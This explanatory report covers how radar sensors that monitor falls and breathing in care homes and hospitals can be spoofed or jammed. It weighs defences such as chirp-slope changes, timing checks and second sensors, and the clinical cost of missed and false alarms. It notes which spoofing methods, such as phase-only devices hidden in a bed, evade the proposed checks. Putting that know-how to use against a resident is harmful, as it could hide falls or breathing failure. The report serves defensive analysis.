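The device described earlier stands 3 m from a radar that sweeps 500 MHz in 100 microseconds. It adds 50 kHz to the beat frequency, which makes a fake person appear at 4.5 m. The radar then sweeps the same 500 MHz in 50 microseconds, which doubles the slope. Each metre then corresponds to 66.7 kHz instead of 33.3 kHz, but the device still adds 50 kHz.

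| Object | 100-microsecond chirp | 50-microsecond chirp |
|---|---|---|
| Real person at 4.5 m | 150 kHz, read as 4.5 m | 300 kHz, read as 4.5 m |
| Fake person made with a frequency shift | 100 + 50 kHz, read as 4.5 m | 200 + 50 kHz, read as 3.75 m |
| Fake person made with phase changes only | 100 kHz, read as 3 m | 200 kHz, read as 3 m |

When the chirp slope changes, the frequency-shifted fake jumps by 0.75 m, or two and a half range bins, which is farther than a sleeping person could move between two chirps. Lazaro and colleagues simulated this test for a tag 10 m from a car radar. When they doubled the slope, the false vehicles moved but the real one kept its position. They couldn't try the test on hardware because their radar kit didn't let them change the chirp within a frame.

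The artificial chest in the bottom row stays in place because its device adds no frequency shift and changes only the phase from chirp to chirp. Nallabolu and colleagues confirm that this version can still deceive a radar with varying slopes. Displacement caused by a real delay, such as the 0.9 m that their device added, doesn't change with the slope either. An attacker who can hide the device in or under the bed doesn't need a frequency shift, so the slope test gives no protection in the case of most concern to a care home.

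Small shifts can also escape notice. Doubling the slope moves a fake by half its displacement from the device. With 0.3 m bins, a fake displaced by less than 0.6 m therefore moves less than one bin. A sensor with 4 cm bins would be much harder to deceive this way.

The slopes have to change unpredictably. Qian and Pathak (2025), in *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, warn that an attacker could estimate each chirp's parameters from the previous frame, or even in real time, and adjust the shift to match. They also found that alternating between two slopes halved the range of speeds the radar could measure. Sending all the chirps of one slope before those of the other kept the full range but made similar speeds harder to separate. The reduced range doesn't matter for a sleeper's chest, which moves very slowly, but a fall detector needs to measure high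 speeds. A bedroom sensor could limit the loss by running the slope test for a fraction of a second at random times, and only while nobody is moving about.

### Irregular timing

Qian and Pathak's defence varies the timing of the chirps instead of their slope. Devices like *mmSpoof* shift the signal's frequency by an amount that turns the phase through a whole number of cycles between chirps, so the radar measures no phase change from the shift. This works only if the chirps come at regular intervals. For example, a shift of 500 kHz completes exactly 50 cycles in 100 microseconds, but if the next chirp comes one microsecond late, it completes 50.5 cycles and the phase jumps by half a cycle. A person walking at 1 m/s moves only a thousandth of a millimetre in that extra microsecond, so a true echo hardly changes.

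A system called SCR sends half the chirps in each frame at regular intervals and randomly varies the timing of the other half by up to 20 microseconds either way. The software computes speeds separately for the two halves. Real objects appear in both, but a frequency-shifted fake appears only in the regular half.

A second check detects smaller frequency shifts, which change the apparent speed but leave the apparent distance almost unchanged. A real moving object causes a Doppler shift proportional to the radar's frequency, which rises during each chirp. Qian and Pathak split a 4 GHz chirp into lower and upper halves whose average frequencies differ by 2 GHz. For an object moving at 1 m/s, the Doppler shift is about 527 Hz overall and differs by about 13 Hz between the halves, whereas a shift added by a device is the same in both.

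The researchers tested SCR with a 77 GHz radar and their own spoofing device, indoors among tables and sofas and outdoors in a car park. SCR distinguished the device from real objects at every distance where the radar could detect the device, up to about 15 m. In one test, the device added a 1 kHz frequency shift, which imitates movement at nearly 2 m/s, at the same distance as a person making a gesture. SCR identified the false movement and left the pattern of the real gesture intact. A device that faked the rapid part of a fall would have to add shifts of similar size, so SCR might expose it too.

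SCR's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Ordinary processing of a frame took 6.5 milliseconds on the laboratory computer, while SCR took 605, so it could handle only 1.6 frames a second. The check on speed took about nine tenths of that time. A bedroom sensor could run the quicker timing check often and the full analysis perhaps once a minute, although its small processor would probably be slower than the laboratory computer's.

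SCR has the same gap as the slope test. The smallest false speed it reliably detected was 0.95 m/s, roughly 300 times the top speed of a sleeper's chest. Phase changes that imitate breathing are so slow that a 20-microsecond delay makes no difference to them. Qian and Pathak think their principle could extend to devices that alter only the phase, but left this for future work.

One extension would be to compare the same breath at two frequencies. A chest that moves 4 mm shifts the phase by 9.7 radians when the chirp is centred on 58 GHz and by 10.6 radians at 63 GHz, whereas a simple phase-changing device would produce the same shift at both. The radar would have to alternate rapidly between the frequencies, because one breath can easily be 9 per cent deeper than the next. An attacker could measure the frequency and scale the phase to match, but that would require a more complicated device.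 A vibrating pad or actuator would still pass because it physically moves, as a chest does.

Qian and Pathak expect that an attacker would have to delay the signal itself to get past the timing check. They consider this extremely difficult on a road, where false distances of tens of metres need delays of a large fraction of a microsecond. This reassurance doesn't apply to bedrooms, where displacing a fake sleeper by 1.5 m takes a delay of only ten nanoseconds, not much more than the six nanoseconds that Nallabolu and colleagues' device added unintentionally.

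They also acknowledge that SCR could help a snooper. A radar that filters out frequency-shifted echoes would also filter out the false people that a privacy device adds to protect a household.

### Challenge and response

In a challenge-response test, the radar changes its transmission without warning and checks whether the echo changes the way a real echo has to. An earlier scheme, PyCRA, applied this idea to magnetic sensors and radio tags. Sun and colleagues applied it to a vehicle radar, using their random phases and frequencies as the challenges.

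The simplest way to challenge a signal is to stop the radar transmitting and keep its receiver on. The echo from a person 5 m away then ends after 33 nanoseconds, and reflections between the walls die out soon after. Any signal still arriving a millisecond later came from another transmitter. A pause of a few milliseconds is long enough for this test and short enough to miss almost none of a fall. The test detects jamming and any attacker who sends chirps on an independent schedule. It also detects a harmless radar in the next room, so a positive result is evidence of interference but not necessarily of an attack.

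A device that returns the radar's signal passes this test, because it stops transmitting when the radar does. Changing the chirp's slope is a better test for a frequency-shifting device, provided that the device can't adapt within the same chirp. Several published attacks adapted much more slowly. *MadRadar* needed about six frames to estimate the radar's settings, and Sun and colleagues' equipment measured the radar in one frame and transmitted in a later one. If the slope changes at random in every frame, an attacker this slow always responds with an outdated chirp.

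A challenge of this kind can't detect passive reflectors such as a metal plate, an absorbing tag or a moving actuator, because they respond instantly to whatever the radar sends, as a wardrobe or a person's chest would. It also can't help when an absorbing tag or a raised threshold hides a resident, because the radar then has no suspicious echo to test.

A sensor could use echoes from the bed frame, wardrobe and walls as a reference for detecting such attacks. These echoes stay nearly constant from day to day, and a new metal panel or sheet of absorbing foam would change them. Because a cleaner moving a chair would change them too, the sensor could prompt staff to confirm the new layout, which would also give them a reason to look for unfamiliar objects.

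### Checks on direction and on the shape of the body

The direction of a false echo can reveal the device that sent it. Kapoor, Vora and Kang (2018), in *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar*, used the multiple beams of a vehicle radar to detect spoofing. In simulations of adaptive cruise control, their method detected attacks and measured distance better than three existing methods. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View*, consider the direction of arrival hard to fake by ordinary changes to a signal. RF-Protect is an exception because it uses a row of antennas.

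A sensor with several antennas can compare the direction of a breathing signal with the known position of the bed. This would expose a spoofing device on a bedside table or behind a side wall, but not one in the bed. The check is easy to add if the sensor already measures direction, but a resident who sleeps in an armchair would trigger a false alarm.

A sufficiently large metasurface can imitate the directions as well. In one experiment in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, the researchers measured the reflections from three objects at seven neighbouring antennas, then replaced each object with a metasurface programmed to reproduce its reflection at all seven. The power of the error was between 1 and 3 per cent of the true signal, while the difference between the two most similar objects was nearly 8 per cent. The researchers didn't need to know how a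 sensor would process the signal. However, the objects were stationary and the bandwidth was only 20 MHz, which is very different from measuring a breathing person over several gigahertz.

The check becomes harder to pass as the sensor measures more parts of the body. With 4 cm range bins, a sleeper's chest, abdomen, shoulders and legs fall into different bins, and breathing moves each by a different amount. A single antenna that returns one signal produces the same movement in every bin where its echo appears. In the metasurface study, fakes became less accurate as they had to match more antennas and frequencies together, which supports checking many body points. The method needs a wide frequency sweep, because a sensor with 30 cm bins can't separate the chest from the abdomen. It could also reject a real person who lies curled up under a heavy quilt.

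Simple checks on echo strength offer less protection. Nallabolu and colleagues adapted their fake person to pass one, and attackers can also learn what to imitate from a published check. The team plans to train a classifier to distinguish electronic targets from human ones.

### A second radar

A second radar on another wall makes it much harder to place a fake person convincingly. Suppose radar A is in one corner of a room and the spoofing device is 3 m away along a wall. Radar B is 4 m from the device, at a right angle to the line from A. The device shifts both radars' signals by the equivalent of 1.5 m, so each radar places the fake person 1.5 m behind the device along its own line of sight. These two positions are 2.1 m apart, whereas both radars would place a real person in the same spot.

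The attacker could use a narrow beam that reaches only one radar, but then the other would detect nobody. To deceive both, the attacker's device would have to return a different signal to each.

The test fails when the device stands where the fake person should be. If it changes only the phase and adds very little delay, both radars measure a breathing object at the device's position, so their readings agree. Two radars may also share a design, a supplier and a software fault. The test also requires a second unit in every room and some coordination of the radars' chirps to prevent interference.

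### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detectors are trained on ordinary signals and flag any that look unusual, so developers don't have to foresee every attack. Sun and colleagues trained one on 3,000 vehicle-radar signals recorded without an attack. For each signal, they calculated how widely the strength and phase varied and how lopsided or sharply peaked the distributions of those values were. The detector flagged 98.9 per cent of 3,000 signals recorded under attack.

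This figure describes only missed attacks, because the test set contained no ordinary signals. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. The false-alarm rate matters more in a care home, where attacks are presumably very rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one minute in a thousand, each sensor would raise 1.4 false warnings a day. A home with 42 beds would have about 60 a day, and staff would soon ignore them.

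*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* cites two detectors for wireless sensing, mmGuard and the 2026 work *Anomaly Detection for Sensing Security*. It argues that such defences make attacks harder but can't catch a fake that matches what the sensor would measure in a real event. An anomaly detector could catch cruder attacks such as RISiren, which produces abrupt steps in the raw signal.

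Gasping, a seizure or a long pause in breathing may produce readings as unusual as those from an attack, particularly if the developer trained the detector on healthy volunteers. A system that discarded unusual readings as manipulation could therefore suppress the alarm for a real medical emergency.

### Sensors that work in another way

A pressure sensor under the bed can help reveal a false radar signal that shows someone asleep there. A radio device can imitate breathing, but it puts no weight on the mattress, so even an attacker with full control over the radar's signal cannot use it to change the pressure reading.

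| Source | Attack on the radar it can reveal | Ordinary cause of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bed pressure sensor | False sleeper in an empty bed | A suitcase or a sitting visitor |
| Thermal sensor | False or hidden person in the room | Thick bedding, a heater or a warm pet |
| Wearable | False heart rate or hidden fall | The resident has taken it off |
| Voice contact | False emergency, or a hidden fall if someone calls | Sleep, deafness or confusion |
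| Staff visit | Almost any false reading | The visit may come too late |

A pressure sensor can show that the person in bed is breathing only if it also measures small movements, as the mats in the sleep study by Ravindran and colleagues did. A staff visit is the most reliable check and the only one likely to find an unfamiliar panel or box. It is also the most expensive, and at night it wakes the resident.

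Two sensors provide independent evidence only if the same fault or attacker can't easily affect both. If a radar and a pressure sensor send their readings through one hub, both can stop reporting when that hub fails. They would also miss a fall in the kitchen if neither covers that room.

The effect of combining sensors depends on the rule for raising an alarm. Suppose a radar detects 90 per cent of falls and gives a false alarm for 50 out of every 1,000 harmless events, such as someone sitting down heavily. A second sensor detects 80 per cent of falls and gives a false alarm for 20 out of every 1,000 harmless events. If their errors are independent, a system that requires both sensors to agree catches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, of falls and gives a false alarm for 1 in every 1,000 harmless events. A system that needs only one sensor to detect a fall misses 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent, of falls,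 but gives a false alarm for 69 in every 1,000 harmless events. If an attacker prevents the radar from detecting any fall, the first system catches none and the second catches 80 per cent.

| Rule | Falls detected | False alarms per 1,000 harmless events | Falls detected with the radar blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 90% | 50 | 0% |
| Second sensor alone | 80% | 20 | 80% |
| Both must agree | 72% | 1 | 0% |
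| Either is enough | 98% | 69 | 80% |

Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but the system then misses 28 falls in 100 instead of 10. It also lets an attacker suppress every alarm by defeating one sensor. If either sensor can trigger an alarm alone, an attacker can cause a false alarm by deceiving whichever is easier to deceive.

A service can vary its response by how many sensors indicate a fall, rather than use one rule for every case. If both sensors indicate a fall, staff go at once. If only one does, the system first calls the resident through a speaker or by phone, and sends someone if there is no answer. In this example, the system would make that call after 26 of every 100 falls and 68 of every 1,000 harmless events. The call slightly delays help in some real emergencies, and a confused resident may say that nothing is wrong.

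### What the device should report when it can't trust the signal

A jammed radar must not report an empty room. Software that looks for breathing could easily make this mistake, because it finds no breathing pattern in either noise or an empty room. The sensor needs a separate "no valid measurement" state, which it should enter when the noise level rises, when it still receives a signal while its own transmitter is paused, or when the usual echoes from the furniture disappear.

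The display should then remove the old heart and breathing rates or clearly mark them with the time of the last valid reading. The German dialysis nurses already distrusted values that didn't update. A frozen reading of 15 breaths a minute is especially dangerous during an attack, because it suggests that someone is asleep there without the attacker having to imitate a sleeping person's signal.

Suspected spoofing needs a different response because the radar still produces a plausible reading. The device should not treat a suspicious reading as evidence that the resident is safe, but it should still pass on an alarm. If the radar shows steady breathing in bed but the pressure sensor registers no weight, the system should ask someone to check. If the radar reports a fall and the signal looks odd, the system should send the alert with a note that the reading may be unreliable. An attacker can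 exploit this policy to cause false alarms, but the voice check can filter out some of them.

The device can rarely distinguish an attack from a faulty cable or a neighbour's radar. Its message should therefore describe what it has measured, such as "strong interference, no valid reading since 02:14", without naming a cause. This would also make it easier for the nurse to find the problem when a raised bed or an overhead frame has blocked the radar's view.

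Short gaps in the readings are too common to alert staff every time. An alert set to go off after five minutes without a reading would never have gone off in the Trondheim ward trial, although the trial's sessions were short. A resident at high risk might need a shorter limit, and a pressure sensor or more frequent visits to cover the gaps.

Someone could also jam a sensor repeatedly until staff tire of the alerts and switch it off. One warning that stays visible until the fault ends is less tiresome than a new alert every few minutes, and staff can go back to scheduled checks in the meantime. The monitoring platform should raise a warning if a sensor stops sending status messages, because a sensor without power or a network connection can't report anything. Saving the raw radar signal from the minutes around a fault would help an engineer find the cause, though it would also record the resident's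 movements and breathing.

When the interference stops, the system should show a bed as occupied only after it has detected the resident again. Someone who was in bed before a ten-minute gap may have got up during it.

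## What missed and false alarms cost in care

The harm from a false radar reading depends on how staff respond, so the same technical error can have opposite effects. If an attacker makes an empty bed look occupied, the false detection becomes a missed alarm for a resident who has got up and fallen in the bathroom, because the system shows someone asleep and sends no bed-exit alert. If an attacker hides a real sleeper, the system reports an empty bed, and staff hurry to someone who is still in bed.

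| Radar reports | What has really happened | What staff probably do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asleep in bed | The resident has got up and may have fallen elsewhere | Nothing until the next round | Long lie, or a confused resident outdoors |
| Nobody on the floor, or "sitting down" | The resident has fallen | Nothing until the next round | Long lie |
| Steady breathing | Breathing has slowed or stopped | Nothing until the next manual check | Late treatment |
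| Empty bed | The resident is asleep | Phone or visit | Woken resident, lost staff time |
| Fall | Nobody has fallen | Phone, visit or call an ambulance | Lost time, slower help for someone else |
| Abnormal breathing | Breathing is normal | Measure again by hand | Woken patient, or needless treatment if nobody measures again |

A false reading of a sleeping person is especially dangerous because it gives staff a reason not to check. In Wuxi, with such a reading, nobody would have phoned and the family would not have visited.

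Suppose a resident falls at a random moment, can't get up and can't make anyone hear. If staff check the room every two hours, the resident waits an hour on average, and half of these falls lead to a long lie. If the only check is one phone call a day, the average wait is 12 hours, and 23 in 24 of these falls lead to a long lie.

### What a bed-exit alarm can prevent

Bed-exit alarms often fail to bring a nurse before the patient falls. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of alarms that warn when someone leaves a bed or chair in *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls*. They note that recent systematic reviews suggest such alarms may not prevent falls, although most of that research tested pressure pads.

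Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues (2026), in *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, compared ceiling-mounted 60 GHz radars with mats that raised a warning when a patient stepped on them. The trial took place on a 12-bed ward in Basel for patients with delirium, a sudden state of confusion. Patients under bed-exit monitoring fell 22.6 times per 1,000 patient days with the mats and 11.5 times with radar.

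Those rates correspond to only about 17 and 12 falls. The adjusted odds of a fall were 3.76 times as high with the mats, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.25 to 11.27. Patients got whichever bed was free, the nurses knew which system they were using, and the ward had helped to develop the radar. Every bed had some kind of alarm, so the trial doesn't show how many more patients would have fallen if an attacker had silenced the radar. Neither system could have prevented the 20 of the 49 falls that happened in bathrooms, corridors and other places outside the monitored area.

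A fall detector is meant to shorten the time a person spends on the floor, since it can't prevent injury from the impact. How much a missed fall matters therefore depends on how much harm the extra time on the floor does.

### How often people lie on the floor for an hour

Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, mostly in Cambridge, for a year. *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), the protocol for a large English study, calls the evidence on long lies "sparse and outdated" and counts only two cohort studies of long-term outcomes, including Fleming and Brayne's.

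During the year, 66 of the participants fell a total of 265 times, and they were alone for 82 per cent of those falls. Twenty people lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. The last column of the table covers only falls in which the person was alone and couldn't get up without help.

| Where the fall happened | Falls | Needed help to get up | Long lie, all falls | Long lie, alone and unable to get up |
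|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own home | 120 | 43% | 13% | 42% |
| Sheltered housing | 62 | 66% | 27% | 44% |
| Care home or hospital | 83 | 100% | 8% | 11% |

Everyone who fell in a care home or hospital needed help to get up, but few lay on the floor for long, presumably because staff were nearby. In sheltered housing, where residents had their own flats and could call a warden, more than a quarter of falls led to a long lie. The time a person spends on the floor seems to depend more on how soon somebody finds them than on whether they can get up.

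Severe cognitive impairment raised the odds of a long lie about eightfold, with a wide confidence interval (2.1 to 31). Many participants had a pendant or call bell, but in most of the falls that led to a long lie, nobody used one. Residents who can't or won't press a button benefit most from radar, but they are the least likely to call for help another way if an attacker defeats it.

Among older people in general, about one in five of those who fall stay on the floor for over an hour, according to an estimate in the English study's protocol. The researchers plan to analyse around 115,000 calls to the Yorkshire ambulance service from 2019 to 2023, and they expect about 16,000 of these (14 per cent) to involve a documented long lie. The records don't include people whom a relative or carer helped up without calling an ambulance.

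### How much harm comes from the delay itself

In Cambridge, people who had a long lie had about four times the odds of a serious injury and of a hospital admission for a fall. The delay didn't necessarily cause either, because an injury such as a broken hip can itself keep someone on the floor.

Of 15 people who had a long lie and weren't already living in care, eight had moved into a care home by the end of the study. They moved at 3.4 times the rate of other people who had fallen. When Fleming and Brayne adjusted for age, sex and mobility, the ratio fell to 2.3, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 7.0, so the data were also compatible with no difference.

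Lying on a hard floor can cause pressure sores, dehydration and hypothermia. It can also break down muscle, which releases substances that damage the kidneys. *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients* reports that falls cause more than half of such muscle breakdown in older people, and that 69 per cent of those affected develop acute kidney injury in hospital.

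Most people who have a long lie don't become this ill. Walters and Baxter, in *Older patients presenting with a fall and long lie*, reviewed the notes of 370 people over 80 who came to a Southampton emergency department after a long lie. Only 4 per cent triggered a kidney-injury warning, and a quarter went home the same day. The length of the lie was not strongly correlated with creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. But 35 per cent of the patients had no recorded test for the enzyme and 16 per cent had no recorded time on the floor, so the review could have missed a link.

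The evidence on deaths is inconclusive. Studies have been small, and they define a long lie differently. *Concept of the term long lie*, a review of how researchers use the phrase, includes one study that set the minimum at 15 minutes and another that set it at seven hours. Many older people also die within a year of a fall for other reasons. *Falls in Older Adults Requiring Emergency Services* followed 3,159 Americans whom ambulances took to hospital after a fall. Of these, 4.7 per cent died within 30 days and 21.1 per cent within a year. Disability and existing illness helped predict who would die.

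Frailty could explain some of the link between delay and death, and research on hip fractures gives a rough idea of how much. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Threshold Effect of Time to Admission on Long-Term Mortality*, studied 2,361 older patients at a hospital in Xi'an. During the first 24 hours after the injury, each hour's delay in reaching hospital was associated with a 1.6 per cent higher long-term risk of death. If that increase compounds hourly, a day's delay corresponds to a risk about 46 per cent higher. *The Clinical Frailty Scale is a valid and independent predictor* found that, among 8,092 Scottish patients with hip fractures, those who were moderately or severely frail had 2.6 to 3.5 times the risk of those who were coping well.

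Zhang and Wang adjusted for illnesses such as dementia and cancer but not for a frailty score. They regard delay partly as a marker of frailty and weak social support. Their patients may also have spent the wait in bed at home rather than on the floor. A missed fall alarm probably adds some risk of death, but we can't tell how much from these studies.

The English study may provide a better answer. It links ambulance, hospital and death records to find out how long a lie has to be before it becomes harmful. The trial registry's entry, *Impact of having a long lie after a fall* (2025), still listed it as ongoing in May 2026. Preventing long lies is worthwhile even if the study finds little effect on survival, because spending hours on a cold floor, in pain and unable to reach a toilet, is itself harmful.

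### When breathing worsens and nobody knows

The evidence that delay is dangerous is stronger for breathing problems in hospital. Many hospitals have a rapid response team of critical-care staff who come to a ward when a patient deteriorates. *Afferent limb failure revisited* (Tirkkonen, Skrifvars and colleagues, 2020) examined 5,568 patients whom these teams had seen in Australia and Finland. For 17 per cent, the ward had called late, after the patient already met the criteria for a call. Only delays over breathing problems were associated with higher hospital mortality, with the odds of death 1.71 times as high. If 10 per cent of patients died without such a delay, about 16 per cent would die with one.

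The first few hours of delay in activating a rapid response team appear to matter most. *Association of time to rapid response team activation with patient outcomes* (2022) found that, in three Pennsylvania hospitals, the odds of death or discharge to a hospice within seven days rose quickly as the delay grew from zero to four hours, then levelled off. *The Impact of Delayed Rapid Response System Activation* (2025), a textbook chapter, cites studies that found a higher risk of death after delays of more than 15 minutes.

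These studies have the same weakness as those on long lies, since patients who get help late may differ from those who get it early. They also examine a different failure, because the patients already met the criteria for a call and the ward was slow to act, whereas a false radar signal could keep the abnormal reading from the staff altogether. On a ward where nurses check vital signs by hand every four hours, an attack that began just after one check could hide a change until the next. That gap covers the whole period in which the odds of death rose in Pennsylvania.

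A normal reading might also discourage a nurse who is already worried about a patient from calling for help. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf*, a study of nurses' experiences of calling rapid response teams, takes its title from the fear of raising a needless alarm, and a screen showing 15 steady breaths a minute could strengthen that fear.

Better monitoring doesn't necessarily save lives. Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, analysed 798 patients who wore a wrist monitor after surgery. For a year, two wards switched between two methods about every four weeks. In one, nurses could see the readings and received alerts. In the other, the readings were hidden except for alerts about extreme values, and nurses relied on checks every four hours.

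Over 48 hours, the typical patient spent 71 minutes with low blood oxygen when nurses could see the readings and 104 minutes when they couldn't. Transfers to intensive care and deaths didn't differ significantly. Only 11 patients died, far too few to rule out an important effect, and emergency alerts may have protected the patients whose readings were hidden. Even when nurses could see the readings, the typical patient spent more than an hour with low oxygen. Khanna and colleagues suggest that alarm fatigue could be one reason nurses didn't do more.

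A radar that measures breathing can't measure blood oxygen, so the trial is only indirect evidence about radar. The trial does support keeping another monitor on patients at risk. Khanna and colleagues cite earlier research in which checks every four hours missed more than 90 per cent of episodes of low oxygen lasting a full hour. If an attacker deceives the radar, manual checks at that interval are a poor substitute.

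### False alarms on wards and in care homes

Alarm fatigue means that staff become slower or less willing to respond because so many alarms need no action. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) cites up to 152 alarms per child per day outside intensive care, of which as few as 1 per cent are clinically important. The Hospitalist describes a study that reviewed hours of video from patients' rooms and found that nearly all alerts on ordinary units needed no action.

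Staff sometimes leave alarms unanswered for reasons other than fatigue. According to *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* (Becker's Hospital Review), researchers watched nine nurses on a children's ward for 61 hours. The nurses decided not to respond to 67 per cent of alarms, most often because the situation reassured them, for example when a medical team was already in the room. That is sensible when a nurse can see the child, but a worker at a monitoring centre who sees only a radar alert has no comparable information.

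On the Basel delirium ward, the radar gave 9.8 warnings per patient per day, compared with 12.3 for the mats. If all 12 beds were occupied and monitored by radar, the ward would get about 117 warnings a day, or one every 12 minutes. Nurses spent an average of 28 minutes per patient per day in the room after radar warnings and 36 minutes after mat warnings. For 12 patients, that comes to 5.6 and 7.1 hours a day.

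Many of these warnings may have been correct, since patients with delirium often try to get up, so the figures measure workload rather than error. With so many warnings, an attacker's false alarms could easily go unnoticed. Five extra warnings a day would increase the ward's total by only about 4 per cent.

When few nursing home staff are free, a false alarm in one room can delay help in another. *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes* describes a home where each nursing assistant looked after 8 to 13 residents, with fewer staff on evening and night shifts. Everyone, including the housekeepers, was expected to respond to alarms, but an assistant who was busy with one resident couldn't leave until that resident was safe. Between 6:45 and 7:45 a.m., when most residents woke, many alarms could go off together. A false fall alert at that hour could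 draw the only free person away from a real alert.

Alarms that sound at the bedside also disturb sleep. In *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, nurses said the noise disturbed both the patient with the alarm and others on the ward. A radar alert can go silently to a nurse's phone, which avoids much of this, but the resident may still wake when somebody comes to check.

Some care homes have given up movement alarms, and Stephen and colleagues trace published accounts of this back to 2011. In one study, up to three quarters of residents had an alarm before the homes cut back. Managers worried that staff waited for alarms to learn what residents needed instead of getting to know them. The same habit would make a silenced radar more harmful, because fewer staff would visit the room without a prompt.

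### One false alarm a month in 1,443 homes

A service can look reliable to each household and still receive many false alarms every day. If each of the 1,443 households in the Nanjing trial had one false alarm a month, the service would receive about 47 a day.

If each household contains one older person and one in four falls each year, the service should expect about one real fall a day. Even if the radar detected every fall, only about 2 per cent of alerts would be real. If overworked staff dismissed one alert in ten without checking it, they would miss about one real fall every ten days. The worn motion sensor described earlier produced around 1.2 false alarms per person per day. At that rate, the same homes would produce more than 1,700 false alarms a day, more than any ordinary community team could check.

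With 47 false alarms a day, a five-minute phone call for each would take nearly four hours. If one resident in ten didn't answer, the team would also have to make about five home visits a day. Sending ambulances instead would lead to about 1,700 needless call-outs a year.

Ambulance services already deal with many falls. *Ambulance responses to older adults who have fallen* reports that about 10 per cent of emergency calls are for people aged 65 and over who have fallen. *Comparing the impact of active floor-rise training with video demonstration* cites an estimate that up to 65 per cent of ambulance call-outs for falls need no medical care beyond helping the person up. This suggests that a trained neighbour or care worker could answer many alerts, though such calls aren't false alarms, because the person couldn't get up alone. Needless call-outs would make other people wait longer, and ambulance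 services may already give low priority to someone on the floor without life-threatening symptoms.

### Where radar is the only safeguard

A missed alarm is most dangerous for someone who lives alone. If they don't wear a pendant, or can't remember to use it, the radar may be the only thing that would report a fall at night. Regular phone calls limit the delay, but someone who falls at night could still wait hours for the morning call. Learning to get up from the floor offers some protection that doesn't depend on a sensor. In the floor-rise study, all the older people in the training group could do this unaided after three to five sessions. This was a small pilot with people who already attended exercise classes, so it doesn't show that frailer people could learn the skill, and nobody can use it with a broken hip.

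Staff in a care home can help only if they go into the resident's room. Families may assume that radar adds to the night rounds, but the manager may have installed it so that staff can make fewer of them. If radar has replaced the rounds, a false signal of a sleeping resident could go undetected until breakfast. Rounds every two hours limit the delay to two hours, though residents lose some sleep.

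On a hospital ward, an electrocardiogram or a finger clip that measures blood oxygen gives staff a reading that a false radar echo can't change. The risk is greater for patients monitored only by radar because burns or infections rule out contact sensors. It also grows if nurses rely on the radar and stop counting breaths themselves.

The Basel delirium ward has staff day and night and doors that open only with a badge, so a confused patient can't easily wander out of the building. But locked doors are no use to a patient who falls beside the bed, and someone with delirium may not think to call for help. The ward therefore depends on its bed-exit system more than most wards do.

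On a psychiatric ward, the patient may be the one who wants to deceive the sensor. Radar could let staff confirm at night that a patient is in bed and breathing without opening the door. But a patient who intends to leave unseen or to self-harm has a strong motive to make the reading look normal, and has all night in the room to try. Self-harm can also become fatal within minutes, much faster than the complications of a long lie after a fall, so a normal radar reading is a weak reason to skip a visual check.

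### Who could attack a care radar, and why

Most radio attacks require the attacker to be close to the sensor, which rules out distant strangers but not the people around a resident. The table lists possible motives, inferred from what each person could gain. It doesn't describe known cases.

| Possible attacker | Access | Possible aim | Easier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive partner or relative | Lives in the home or visits | Hide that the resident is hurt or out of bed | Unplug the sensor or cancel the alert |
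| Dishonest carer | Works in the room and may handle alerts | Conceal a missed round or an unattended fall | Mark a real alert as false |
| Extortionist | Usually none to the room | Threaten to disable many sensors | Attack the network |
| Resident or patient | Constant | Keep some privacy, or go home sooner | Turn the sensor away or unplug it |

Attackers nearly always have an easier method than building a device that imitates a breathing chest. The Basel system, for example, lets nurses classify false alarms on their phones, and a dishonest carer with the same option could dismiss a real alert.

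A radio attack has the advantage of leaving a normal-looking record. Unplugging a sensor should trigger a fault message, and a dismissed alert may remain in a log with the carer's name, but a radio signal that fakes a sleeping person triggers neither a fault message nor an alert. If services improve their logs and fault messages, the simple methods will become riskier, and a determined attacker may have more reason to try radio. Few people could do so today, but more could if somebody sold a ready-made device. Yucheng Xie, who helped to develop the wearable actuator that imitates a chest, told DeFusco that the attack needed only "relatively simple hardware".

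Residents may interfere with a radar because they dislike being watched, not because they want to harm anyone. They might use a masking device, which researchers developed to protect privacy, without realising that it could also hide a fall.

### One room or a whole network

An attack on the network can reach many more people than one on the radio path. At the Def Con security conference in 2018, Douglas McKee of McAfee presented an attack on patient monitors. Pharmaceutical Technology described how an attacker could attach a device to a patient's equipment and send false vital signs to the hospital's monitoring system. In the worst case, doctors would treat an emergency that didn't exist, and the treatment would kill the patient.

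Security specialists told the publication that ordinary patients had little to fear. Javvad Malik of AlienVault pointed out that the attacker needed physical access to the patient and had to install a device. Lee Munson of Comparitech thought that even a high-profile target would be unlikely to suffer much more than inconvenience. Their reasoning makes sense when the attacker is a stranger who has to get into a hospital, but it is less reassuring for a resident at home, where a hostile relative may have a key and hours alone with the equipment.

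McKee's attack and radar spoofing both affect one patient at a time, but the false data enters at different points. A hospital could encrypt and authenticate the messages from its monitors so that the central station rejects forged ones. This wouldn't stop a false radar echo, because the genuine sensor would measure it, encrypt it and send it as a valid reading.

Attackers can also target parts of modern radar systems beyond the bedside. In Basel, the sensors sent their data over the hospital's wired network to the manufacturer's cloud service, where neural networks analyzed the data for bed exits, and warnings then went to the nurses' phones. The contact mats in the comparison rooms sent their signals through the same phone application, so an attacker who disabled it could have stopped alerts from both systems.

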